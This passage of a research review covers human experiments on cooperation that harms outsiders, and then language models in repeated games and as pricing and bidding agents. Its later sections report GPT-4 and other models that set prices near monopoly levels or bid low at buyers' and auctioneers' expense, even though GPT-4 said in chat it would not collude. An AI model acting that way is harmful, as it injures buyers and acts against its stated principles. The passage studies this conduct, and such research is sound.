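Members of the other team made the same choices and could do harm in return, so they were not strictly outsiders. The 101 students analysed in the first experiment invested an average of 3.72 tokens in their own team when this did not hurt the other team and 2.75 when it did. For the 174 students in the second experiment, the averages were 3.56 and 2.74. The fall came from students with a prosocial value orientation, who invested about 2 tokens less in the first experiment and 1.5 less in the second when investing hurt the other team. The more selfish students hardly changed their investment.

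Aaldering and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that a chance to get ahead of the other team would raise investment. They based this on two theories. Social identity theory holds that people draw self-esteem from their group's standing relative to others, and group selection theory holds that cooperation within groups evolved because it helped groups win conflicts. The researchers favour a third account, in which people help their group because they expect its members to do the same. Students who expected their teammates to invest did invest more themselves.

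This counts against part of Johnsen and Kvaløy's argument, which draws on some of the same work by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner. It doesn't count against the idea that ties grow through experience, because teammates in Amsterdam were not necessarily in the laboratory at the same time and so had little chance to become attached to each other.

A concern for the total payoff could also explain the first two results. A token invested in a player's own team earns that team 2 euros, but in the harmful version it also costs the other team 1 euro. The net gain is 1 euro, the same as from keeping the token. The third experiment, with 169 students, offered both a harmless and a harmful team pool. Out of 10 euros, students put an average of 2.94 into the harmless pool and 0.91 into the harmful one. Both pools paid their team the same, so students could spare the other team without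 losing money. Most people evidently don't want to hurt another group for its own sake, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would give up to avoid it.

For some of these students, the researchers also raised the return on each euro invested in the common pool from 2 euros to 3.20. Investment in the harmless team pool did not fall, even among prosocial students. Aaldering and colleagues infer that these students were not simply maximising the total. That seems right for the choice between the harmless team pool and the common pool, but it doesn't explain why they avoided the harmful pool, which created less than the harmless one.

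### Whether guilt explains the restraint

*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, by Haucap, Heldman and Rau, reports a single-round experiment and appeared in a journal in 2024. The January 2023 version says the experiment was run online with students in Düsseldorf, 258 of whom were insiders. The insiders were paired, and each chose a high or a low price. Each earned 14 euros if both chose high and 10 if both chose low. If they chose differently, the one with the low price earned 16 and the other 8. A third person had 6 euros and, in one version of the game, lost 3 if both insiders chose high.

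The harm reduced cooperation from 52 to 38 per cent. Among women it fell from 52 to 32 per cent, and among men from 51 to 46. The fall among women is clear, but the evidence that women respond more than men is weaker, because the difference between the two falls is significant only at the 10 per cent level and loses significance when Haucap and colleagues control for personality and preferences. Pessimism about their partners does not explain why women cooperated less in the harmful version, since slightly more women than men expected their partner to cooperate. Adjusting for these expectations widened the gap between the sexes in that version.

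To measure guilt, the researchers used nine everyday scenes from TOSCA-3, a psychological questionnaire. In one, you are driving and hit a small animal. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to feel bad for not having been more alert, which counts toward guilt, and to think "I'm terrible", which counts toward shame. The researchers then statistically combined guilt and shame into a single score. When cooperation caused harm, women with scores above the median cooperated 22 per cent of the time, and the other women 52 per cent. The score made no clear difference among men, and it didn't predict cooperation in either sex when cooperation caused no harm.

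The abstract's "guilt-averse women" are therefore women prone to guilt or shame, and the data cannot separate the two. Only 79 women were insiders in the harmful version. They also answered the questionnaire after the game, so someone who had just spared a stranger may have described herself as more conscientious. Inequity aversion is another possible explanation, because the third person started level with the insiders but always ended up with less than either of them, and the harm widened the gap. Concern only for the three players' combined payoff is less plausible, since mutual cooperation still produced the largest sum, 31 euros compared with 30 after a lone defection.

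TOSCA-3 measures a tendency to feel bad after doing wrong, whereas Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula describes guilt about disappointing someone's expectations. The difference affects which sex appears more guilt-averse. *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* (Nihonsugi, Tanaka and Haruno, 2022) used the expectation-based definition in a trust game and found stronger guilt aversion among men in both countries. This doesn't contradict the Düsseldorf result, but it rules out the general claim that women cooperate less in harmful games because they are more guilt-averse.

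*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025), by Catherine Molho and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on guilt, with 7,978 participants, but it does not cover cooperation between insiders. Participants played a dictator game, in which one person chooses between a selfish and a generous division of money and a stranger has to accept it. Some participants saw how their choice would affect the stranger. Others could avoid finding out, although the information was free. Another group saw the effect and knew that their choices would appear online.

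Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that on average 60 per cent of choices were generous when participants had full information, and 41 per cent when they could avoid it. Making choices public had a negligible effect, though the audience consisted of strangers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, in Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), *Guilt- and Shame-Driven Prosociality Across Societies*.

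More guilt-prone people responded more strongly to the information, but people in countries that give guilt more importance did not. The questionnaire in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) measured how much guilt people expected to feel relative to shame after offences such as lying or fraud. The Düsseldorf score added the two emotions together, so the studies link generosity and restraint to different traits. Guilt may not fully explain the information effect either. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) argue in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that people avoid such information for several reasons.

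The 20-country study is strong evidence that people treat a stranger better when they cannot overlook the harm to him. It provides no evidence on how people act when sparing the stranger means letting down a partner, which is the conflict an insider faces.

### Why the results differ

The difference between one-shot and repeated games doesn't explain the Stavanger data well, because harm to the organisation lowered cooperation even in the first match, which was already a repeated game. The drop was about 20 points both in the opening round and over the whole match, which agrees with the one-shot results from Düsseldorf and from Engel and Zhurakhovska's experiment in Bonn. The reversal came after students had played many matches, and nobody in Düsseldorf or Bonn had comparable practice. It may therefore depend on experience rather than on the chance to reward and punish one partner.

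Other repeated games also produced no rise. Delaney and Jacobson found none over eight rounds. Johnsen and Kvaløy cite bribery experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues in which a briber and an official built a relationship over many rounds. Harm to the public neither stopped them nor increased corruption.

Sparing the outsider costs players nothing in a single round, but it does cost them money in repeated play. In Stavanger, two students who kept cooperating earned more than two who kept defecting, so sparing the organisation usually reduced their earnings. As they learned this, their concern for the organisation may have weakened. That could explain why cooperation rose to the level of the baseline group, but not why it went higher.

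The same limit applies to every fixed feature of the Stavanger design. The outsider was just as diffuse in the last match as in the first, so diffuseness alone cannot have turned a fall into a rise. Gender balance doesn't explain the rise either. The group with the outsider was 67 per cent women, compared with 50 per cent in the baseline, and going by the Düsseldorf results this should have lowered cooperation slightly. Fixed features could still explain why restraint faded in Stavanger and might last elsewhere.

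One difference is that collusion only deprived the organisation of a gain, whereas outsiders in Bonn and Düsseldorf lost money they already had. None of these experiments described the same payoffs both as a loss and as a missed gain, so the importance of this difference is conjecture. The Amsterdam experiments come closest to testing it. About two-thirds of students withheld gains from the other team by putting more into their own team's pool than into the common pool, but they invested less when their own pool took money from the other team. The own-team pool also returned more to the investor, so selfishness may partly explain why they withheld gains.

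The harm in Stavanger was also diffuse. The organisation serves the whole university, and the students themselves were among those who lost out. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports that people feel more guilt when the harm is greater and when they are more responsible for it. A loss of a third of a euro spread over thousands of students may therefore cause little guilt. It may also give people an excuse for selfishness, and Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image?*, found that a disposition to guilt stopped explaining generosity once people had such an excuse. Applying either result to collusion is conjecture. Delaney and Jacobson made the only direct comparison of outsiders, between people in the same room and people elsewhere, but the two groups differed in more than contact.

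Whether insiders are richer than outsiders may also matter, since insiders in Engel and Rockenbach's experiment seemed to care about their standing relative to the outsiders. In Düsseldorf the outsider always ended up with less than either insider, while an organisation has no personal income for insiders to compare with their own. Wealth could have contributed to the different results, but no experiment has varied it in a repeated game between two insiders.

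| Study | Conditions | Effect of harm to others | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Iest and colleagues | One round; outsider gains less | No overall effect; lower than with an unaffected outsider | Weak, small groups |
| Engel and Rockenbach | Repeated group game; outsiders' wealth varies | No fall in contributions due to harm | Moderate; accounts stress different comparisons |
| Delaney and Jacobson | Eight rounds; groups of four | Falls by half for outsiders in the same room, not for those elsewhere | Moderate; reason unclear |
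| Engel and Zhurakhovska | One round; outsider loses money | Falls steeply as the loss grows | Good for the fall, weak for guilt as its cause |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, first match | Repeated; organisation forgoes a gain | Falls by about 20 points | Moderate |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, later matches | Same game, experienced players | Rises by 16 to 21 points | Weak to moderate, six sessions |
| Aaldering and colleagues | Teams of four; the other team also chooses | Falls, mainly among prosocial people | Good, three experiments |
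| Haucap and colleagues | One round; outsider loses money and ends up poorest | Falls by 14 points, clearly among women | Good for the fall, weaker for gender and guilt |
| Molho and colleagues | Dictator game; no partner | More generosity when people cannot avoid knowing the consequences | Strong, but not a test of cooperation |

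## Language models in repeated games without an outsider, 2023 to 2026

The Stavanger experiment could find an effect of harm only by comparison with a group that played without an outsider. Experiments on language models need a similar baseline, but one cooperation rate cannot serve for every model and prompt. Some models almost always cooperate, others almost never do, and adding one sentence to the prompt can move a model from one extreme to the other.

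### The models of 2023 and 2024

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that one defection, which is how the grim trigger strategy would respond. The result held when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, and when they replaced points with dollars or coins.

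Whether GPT-4 forgave a defection depended on how the prompt described its partner. When told that the other player would defect once and cooperate from then on, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most against a partner whose moves are already fixed. When told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three. People also forgive more readily when they know that a partner can make mistakes.

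Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, reported more cooperative behaviour from Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100-round games against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 across games. Llama 2 rarely cooperated when the program's rate was 40 per cent or lower, but its cooperation rose steeply once that rate passed 60 per cent. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless the program always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds even with the least cooperative programs, but it did not cooperate in every round with a program that always cooperated.

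The researchers also estimated which known strategy best explained each model's moves. Llama 3's play resembled grim trigger throughout. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's play resembled grim trigger when they faced hostile programs and unconditional cooperation when they faced friendlier ones. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models cooperate at least as much as a typical person.

This comparison between models and humans is shaky because the human strategies come from experiments in which people played other people, while the models played random programs. A random program never reacts, so cooperating with it brings no later reward, and a player who notices this earns the most by always defecting. Llama 2 tolerated a partner that defected in a quarter of the rounds, but this could be generosity or a failure to notice that the partner never reacted. Without results from people playing the same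 programs, it is hard to say which models are nicer than humans.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason before answering cooperate less. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose one of two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among them. If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The prompt did not tell the agents what to aim for.

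| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Share of choices contributing 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | standard | 18.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | standard | 14.88 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 14.34 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | standard | 13.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.57 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.28 | 7% |
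| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.24 | 51% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.39 | 69% |

Every standard model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the human experiment that the study adapted, and only Llama matched them. But people mostly punished low contributors, while the models, including Llama, mostly handed out rewards.

The table doesn't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The two types of model differ in their whole training, and within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort. That trend is also weak evidence, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview figure. Contributions also depended partly on which group the agents chose. The o1-mini agents joined the group with rewards and punishments only 28 per cent of the time, so they usually played where nobody could penalise them for keeping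 their tokens.

### Single rounds and repetition in 2026

By 2026 the divide between reasoning and standard models was less clear. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, a public good game and two other games in which self-interest leads to a poor joint result. In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected consistently, usually every time, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though in the public good game it free-rode roughly 80 per cent of the time.

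The researchers then had the same players meet repeatedly, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and showed them the last three rounds. They measured earnings on a scale from 0, if all players defect, to 1, if all cooperate. Average earnings across the four games rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 with repetition. Their prisoner's dilemma used T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so cooperation can last only if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. At 0.8, grim trigger beats constant defection if a player thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that her partner follows it too. Cooperation was therefore fairly low-risk, yet the models captured only a little over half of the available gain across the four games.

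Repetition helped much less when partners changed every round. The models could see what a new partner had done in earlier rounds, so a defector could get a bad reputation. But earnings reached only 0.32, and fell to 0.23 when the prompt also described how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models punished known defectors, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no history.

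Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Average earnings rose to 0.99 when games were repeated, but fell to 0.02 when they lasted a single round, because the more cooperative models died out. The simulation reused payoffs from earlier games, so the models did not learn, but it suggests that selecting agents by their earnings can favour cooperation in repeated games. If the agents were sellers, the same selection could favour collusion.

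One reservation about Tewolde and colleagues' experiment is that the prompt told each model to maximise its own points. Pal and colleagues found that adding "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already based the reward on total points turned Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o into near-constant defectors. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment also cooperated when the game was repeated, so the instruction doesn't always have this effect. But their defection in single rounds doesn't show what they do when nobody gives them a goal. Such an instruction is a bigger problem in experiments where a gain has a moral downside, because it tells the model to disregard that downside.

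### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of about 37 per cent for humans in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or whether it was a reasoning model.

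Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. By Affonso's own figures, a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defections nearly double, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent of choices, although he warns that it would get 33 times as many.

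The ranking also depends on the partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed programs, while nine frontier models played only the programs, with one trial for each pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 49 per cent of the time overall, instead of 71.5, with partners who cooperated in half of the rounds. GPT-5 Nano would score close to zero with any partner, so the gap between the extremes is real, but small differences in the middle of the ranking may reflect only which partners each model had.

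### Whether models cooperate conditionally

Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a conditional cooperator, as do most of the models whose strategies Pal and colleagues elicited. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Opening round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
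|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | about 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models continued mutual cooperation, and four always defected after a partner exploited them. They differed mainly in whether and how they returned to cooperation. GPT-4o never did, a strategy called grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 punished for one round and then cooperated again, a strategy called Forgiver.

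Forgiver does well among cooperative partners, but a constant defector can exploit it. The defector's payoff alternates between 5, when Forgiver cooperates, and 1, when Forgiver punishes. The average is 3, the same as for steady cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will stop makes defecting slightly more profitable.

A conditional cooperator should also consider how long the game is likely to last. Pal and colleagues told the models the chance that the game would stop after each round, with continuation probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 played the same way at all four. As the expected length of the game fell, Gemini cooperated less often in the first round and GPT-5 became less willing to resume cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also found that changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference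 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. All the values in both experiments met the theoretical condition for lasting cooperation, so a model that ignored them wasn't necessarily making a mistake. People do respond to such changes, though, especially with practice.

Pal also told the five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four still cooperated in all ten, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. Affonso reports a similar split. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds and in none of its tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. He suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself. But Claude was playing fixed programs, some of which defect, and it almost always responds to defection by defecting, so the 57 per cent may mean that it cooperated to the end with nearly every partner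 that was still cooperating.

Results for the same model can conflict badly. Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating in all 50 of Pal's trials and contributed the most in Guzman Piedrahita's public goods game. In Affonso's data, however, it cooperated after only 14 per cent of a partner's cooperative moves and 22 per cent of defections, which would be the reverse of reciprocity. A possible reason is that Affonso pooled ten games, including the El Farol bar game, where doing the opposite of the other players can be sensible because players gain by staying away when others go. The studies also used different sampling temperatures and prompts.

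A game with a shared threshold shows more clearly that cooperative moves need not reflect the incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents 40 units and let it contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target benefits the group only when p is above one half. In the original experiment, human groups reached it in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when p was 0.1.

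At every positive risk, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed close to the equal share of 20, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent. Those contributions helped nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain them. When Huynh and colleagues told each agent that only its own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but Grok still gave 36.7. They call such steady contributions a default, meaning only that the amounts hardly vary with the risk.

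For the four models other than Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained at most 5 per cent. Gemini, Luna and Qwen gave less when their partners always contributed the maximum than when their partners gave nothing, so they weren't simply reciprocating. The generous partners reached the target on their own, which meant any further contribution was wasted. A prisoner's dilemma better separates reciprocity from this kind of calculation, because cooperation there always benefits the partner.

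Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing the equal share or nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amounts. A model may therefore state correctly that high prices hurt buyers and still set prices as if they didn't. Asking a model about the harm can test whether it identifies the harm, but not whether the harm affects its moves.

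### Longer histories, further training and similar partners

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the amount of history in the prompt affects cooperation. They had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a continuation probability of 0.99. Each agent could see between zero and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92.1 per cent of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it saw two past rounds and in 20.6 per cent when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above regardless of how many past rounds the agents saw.

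The researchers suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history keeps both in the prompt. Old defections soon drop out when only two rounds are visible, but when 80 are visible they can influence many later choices, each of which may add another defection to the record. As evidence, the researchers report that cooperation largely recovered when they replaced the visible history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length. They also report that the decline was often smaller when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

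Showing a model more history can also increase cooperation. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against a program that always defected. When Llama 2 saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When it saw the whole game, it drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds, possibly because it handled the long prompt poorly. If so, a history's length can affect play as well as its content.

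Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could prevent the decline. They collected reasoning texts from the public good game, kept those that discussed long-term gains, and trained a small add-on to Mistral-7B on them. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not used in training. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the selected texts ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating. Either way, a modest amount of extra training can greatly change a model's baseline rate of cooperation, which may partly explain why models from different developers differ so much.

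An agent's choice to cooperate could also depend on how similar it believes its partner is to itself. In many of these experiments both players were copies of one model, but the prompts of Pal and Affonso mention only "another agent" or "another player". Suppose an agent takes its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose, and expects the two choices to match with probability s. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3s and defecting has one of s + 5(1 − s). Cooperation is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, even in a single round. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because neither player's choice causes the other's. A model may still reason this way, so an experiment on harm to outsiders should describe the partner in the same words with and without the outsider.

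### Leaving room for an effect of harm

In the Düsseldorf experiment, harm to a third person lowered cooperation by 14 percentage points. GPT-5 Nano could not show such a fall, because its cooperation rate starts at 1.5 per cent, and neither could the many models that always defect in single rounds. A model that always cooperates could show a fall, but not the increase that Johnsen and Kvaløy found among experienced players. If it also cooperates when doing so loses it points and helps nobody, its failure to react to an outsider's loss is weak evidence of how it treats harm in particular.

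When a model's answers hardly vary, changing the payoffs would reveal more than repeating the same question, because repetition wouldn't show a concern for the outsider that is too weak to change the usual answer. In one series of games, Pal and colleagues set R at 10, S at 0, T at 10 + x and P at x, so that x is what a player gives up by cooperating. The threshold for lasting cooperation is then x/10. If mutual cooperation also takes h points from an outsider, and each of these points has weight w in the model's choices, the threshold becomes (x + wh)/10.

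An experimenter could therefore hold the continuation probability constant, raise x until the model stops cooperating, and repeat the series with the outsider added. If the model first stopped at x = 6 and now stops at x = 4, it acts as if the outsider's loss were equivalent to 2 points of its own. This could work for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cooperated less as x rose. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at every x below 10, so there is no switching point to compare.

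## Sellers and bidders that cooperate against buyers, 2024 to 2026

Much of the evidence on language models that cooperate at outsiders' expense comes from simulated markets, where the outsiders are the buyers. This evidence is hard to interpret because the agents learn a lot about profits but very little about buyers.

### A market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a standard model from economics in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, seller 1 sells

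q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units per period and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. You can think of 100 potential buyers who choose one product, the other or neither. The 1 in the denominator represents those who buy nothing.

The competitive price is 1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing only her own price. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 for each, which is the monopoly price. If the sellers can choose only between these two prices, the formula gives the following results.

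| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 and 22.3 | 71.5 |
| One charges 1.47, the other 1.92 | 36.8 and 11.8 | 59.0 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 and 33.7 | 32.7 |

Buyers' benefit is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay. For this formula, it equals 25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator.

The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 36.8, R = 33.7, P = 22.3 and S = 11.8, and charging 1.92 is the cooperative move. When both sellers raise their price from 1.47 to 1.92, they gain about 23 between them and buyers lose about 39. The 73 people who still buy pay 0.45 more each, which accounts for 33 of that loss, and the 21 who stop buying lose the rest. When only one seller raises her price, buyers lose about a third as much.

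Sellers can easily sustain high prices in this market. If they can choose only these two prices, cooperation can last when the continuation probability is at least 0.21. If they can choose any price, a seller would undercut a rival charging 1.92 by charging 1.66 and earn 41.2, which raises the minimum probability to 0.39.

### What GPT-4 charged

Fish and colleagues had a separate GPT-4 agent set each seller's price. They chose GPT-4 because it had performed best when they tested several models as monopolists. Each run lasted 300 periods. Before each decision, the agent saw its unit cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not include the demand formula or state that the rival was also a program. The agents could not send messages.

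The instructions made the user's long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY" and came in two versions. One told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other allowed risky or aggressive exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second version, which mentioned undercutting, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, each about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the first, prices were clearly higher, total profits came close to the monopoly level, and some sellers even charged more than 1.92.

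The two versions differ in several phrases, so we don't know which phrase made the difference. When asked, agents given the first version consistently answered that a lower price sells more, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. A firm could therefore unintentionally raise prices for its buyers by choosing an innocent-looking instruction. Asking the model beforehand might not warn the firm, because in an ordinary chat GPT-4 replied that it would not help sellers collude and called the practice illegal and unethical.

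A third version asked agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. This should act like a lower continuation probability and weaken cooperation, as it had in an earlier experiment with human sellers. The average price over 12 runs was again 1.69. But the instruction did not specify how strong the preference should be, and with a threshold of 0.39, the agents could discount the future heavily and still have a selfish reason to keep prices high.

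Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions, where low bids benefit the bidders at the auctioneer's expense. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each of them, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit. Agents earned an average of 0.115v when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.006v when it included a reminder that higher bids win more often. If both agents bid almost nothing, each would earn about 0.5v on average, so even the agents given the first reminder earned less than a quarter of the possible profit.

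### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes give some evidence about why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of completed runs, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence and asked for a new price. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the price by 0.039 compared with the original run, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes could partly reflect the loss of the agent's other notes, but both kinds of sentence involved that loss, so the difference of nearly 0.08 between them shows that the content of the notes matters. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

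Evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. In runs with the first version of the instructions, agents cut their price by about 1 cent in the period after a rival cut its price by 10 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but a seller with no interest in punishment also has a reason to follow a cut. If her rival drops from 1.92 to 1.47, her most profitable reply drops from 1.66 to 1.47, or about 4 cents for every 10, which is more than the agents cut.

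Such a mild reaction wouldn't deter undercutting either. A seller that charges 1.66 against a rival's 1.92 gains 7.4 in one period and, if the reaction is of the estimated size, loses only about 2.6 over all later periods. Responses to large cuts may have been stronger than this average. Still, the data are better evidence that sellers feared price wars than that they actually retaliated.

High prices can arise even where retaliation is impossible. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), each agent had a small language model attached, but a separate program set the price. That program used Q-learning, so it kept a table of how profitable each price had been and updated it with experience. The main results therefore concern simple learning programs, not language models.

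Some of these agents kept the same rival throughout, and others repeatedly changed rivals. Keeping the same rival raised average profits over training by 27 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95 per cent interval 20 to 35 per cent). The prices agents settled on rose just as much when they could not see the rival's price, and so could not punish a cut, as when they could. Arslan and colleagues suggest that two agents that always meet learn from the same run of prices, so when both happen to charge a lot, both record a good result and their estimates rise together without either reacting to the other. The researchers made predictions to test this idea, and about half came out in the expected direction.

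The researchers also tested language models that set prices directly, without further training. Two Qwen2.5 models priced higher with a permanent rival when the prompt left out the rival's price, but did not do so consistently when the prompt included it. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B priced high with either kind of rival. These models are small and the tests were exploratory, so they provide little evidence about the systems companies would use in 2026.

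### Newer models and unlike sellers

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, using the first version of the instructions and a newer way of storing notes. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Average profit was 27.2, 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. If both sellers had steadily charged 1.79, they would have earned about 32.5 each, so their prices must have differed or fluctuated. GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit with the same instructions. In the group's follow-up work, Claude and Gemini models also set high prices, to varying degrees.

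Most of these runs pair an agent with a copy of itself, which may make cooperation easier than between competing firms. Fish and colleagues tested this by giving the two GPT-4 sellers different versions of the instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second version charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm in that market would have a reason to choose the second version, and if its rival did the same, buyers would benefit.

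*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question by varying how patient the agents are and what data they can see. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* that the Keppo paper found collusion weakens when agents differ in the ways typical of real deployments. Results from identical agents may therefore overstate the danger of collusion where firms buy different systems, though not where many firms buy the same one.

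Collusion can also take forms other than a high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with persistent memory chose how much of several goods to supply. The firms could not message each other, but they came to specialise in different goods, which reduced competition.

### Auctions in which the agents can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to the buyer. In each round, sellers named asking prices and buyers named bids. A seller and a buyer traded at the average of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In some sessions sellers could also send each other messages,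 as members of real cartels usually do.

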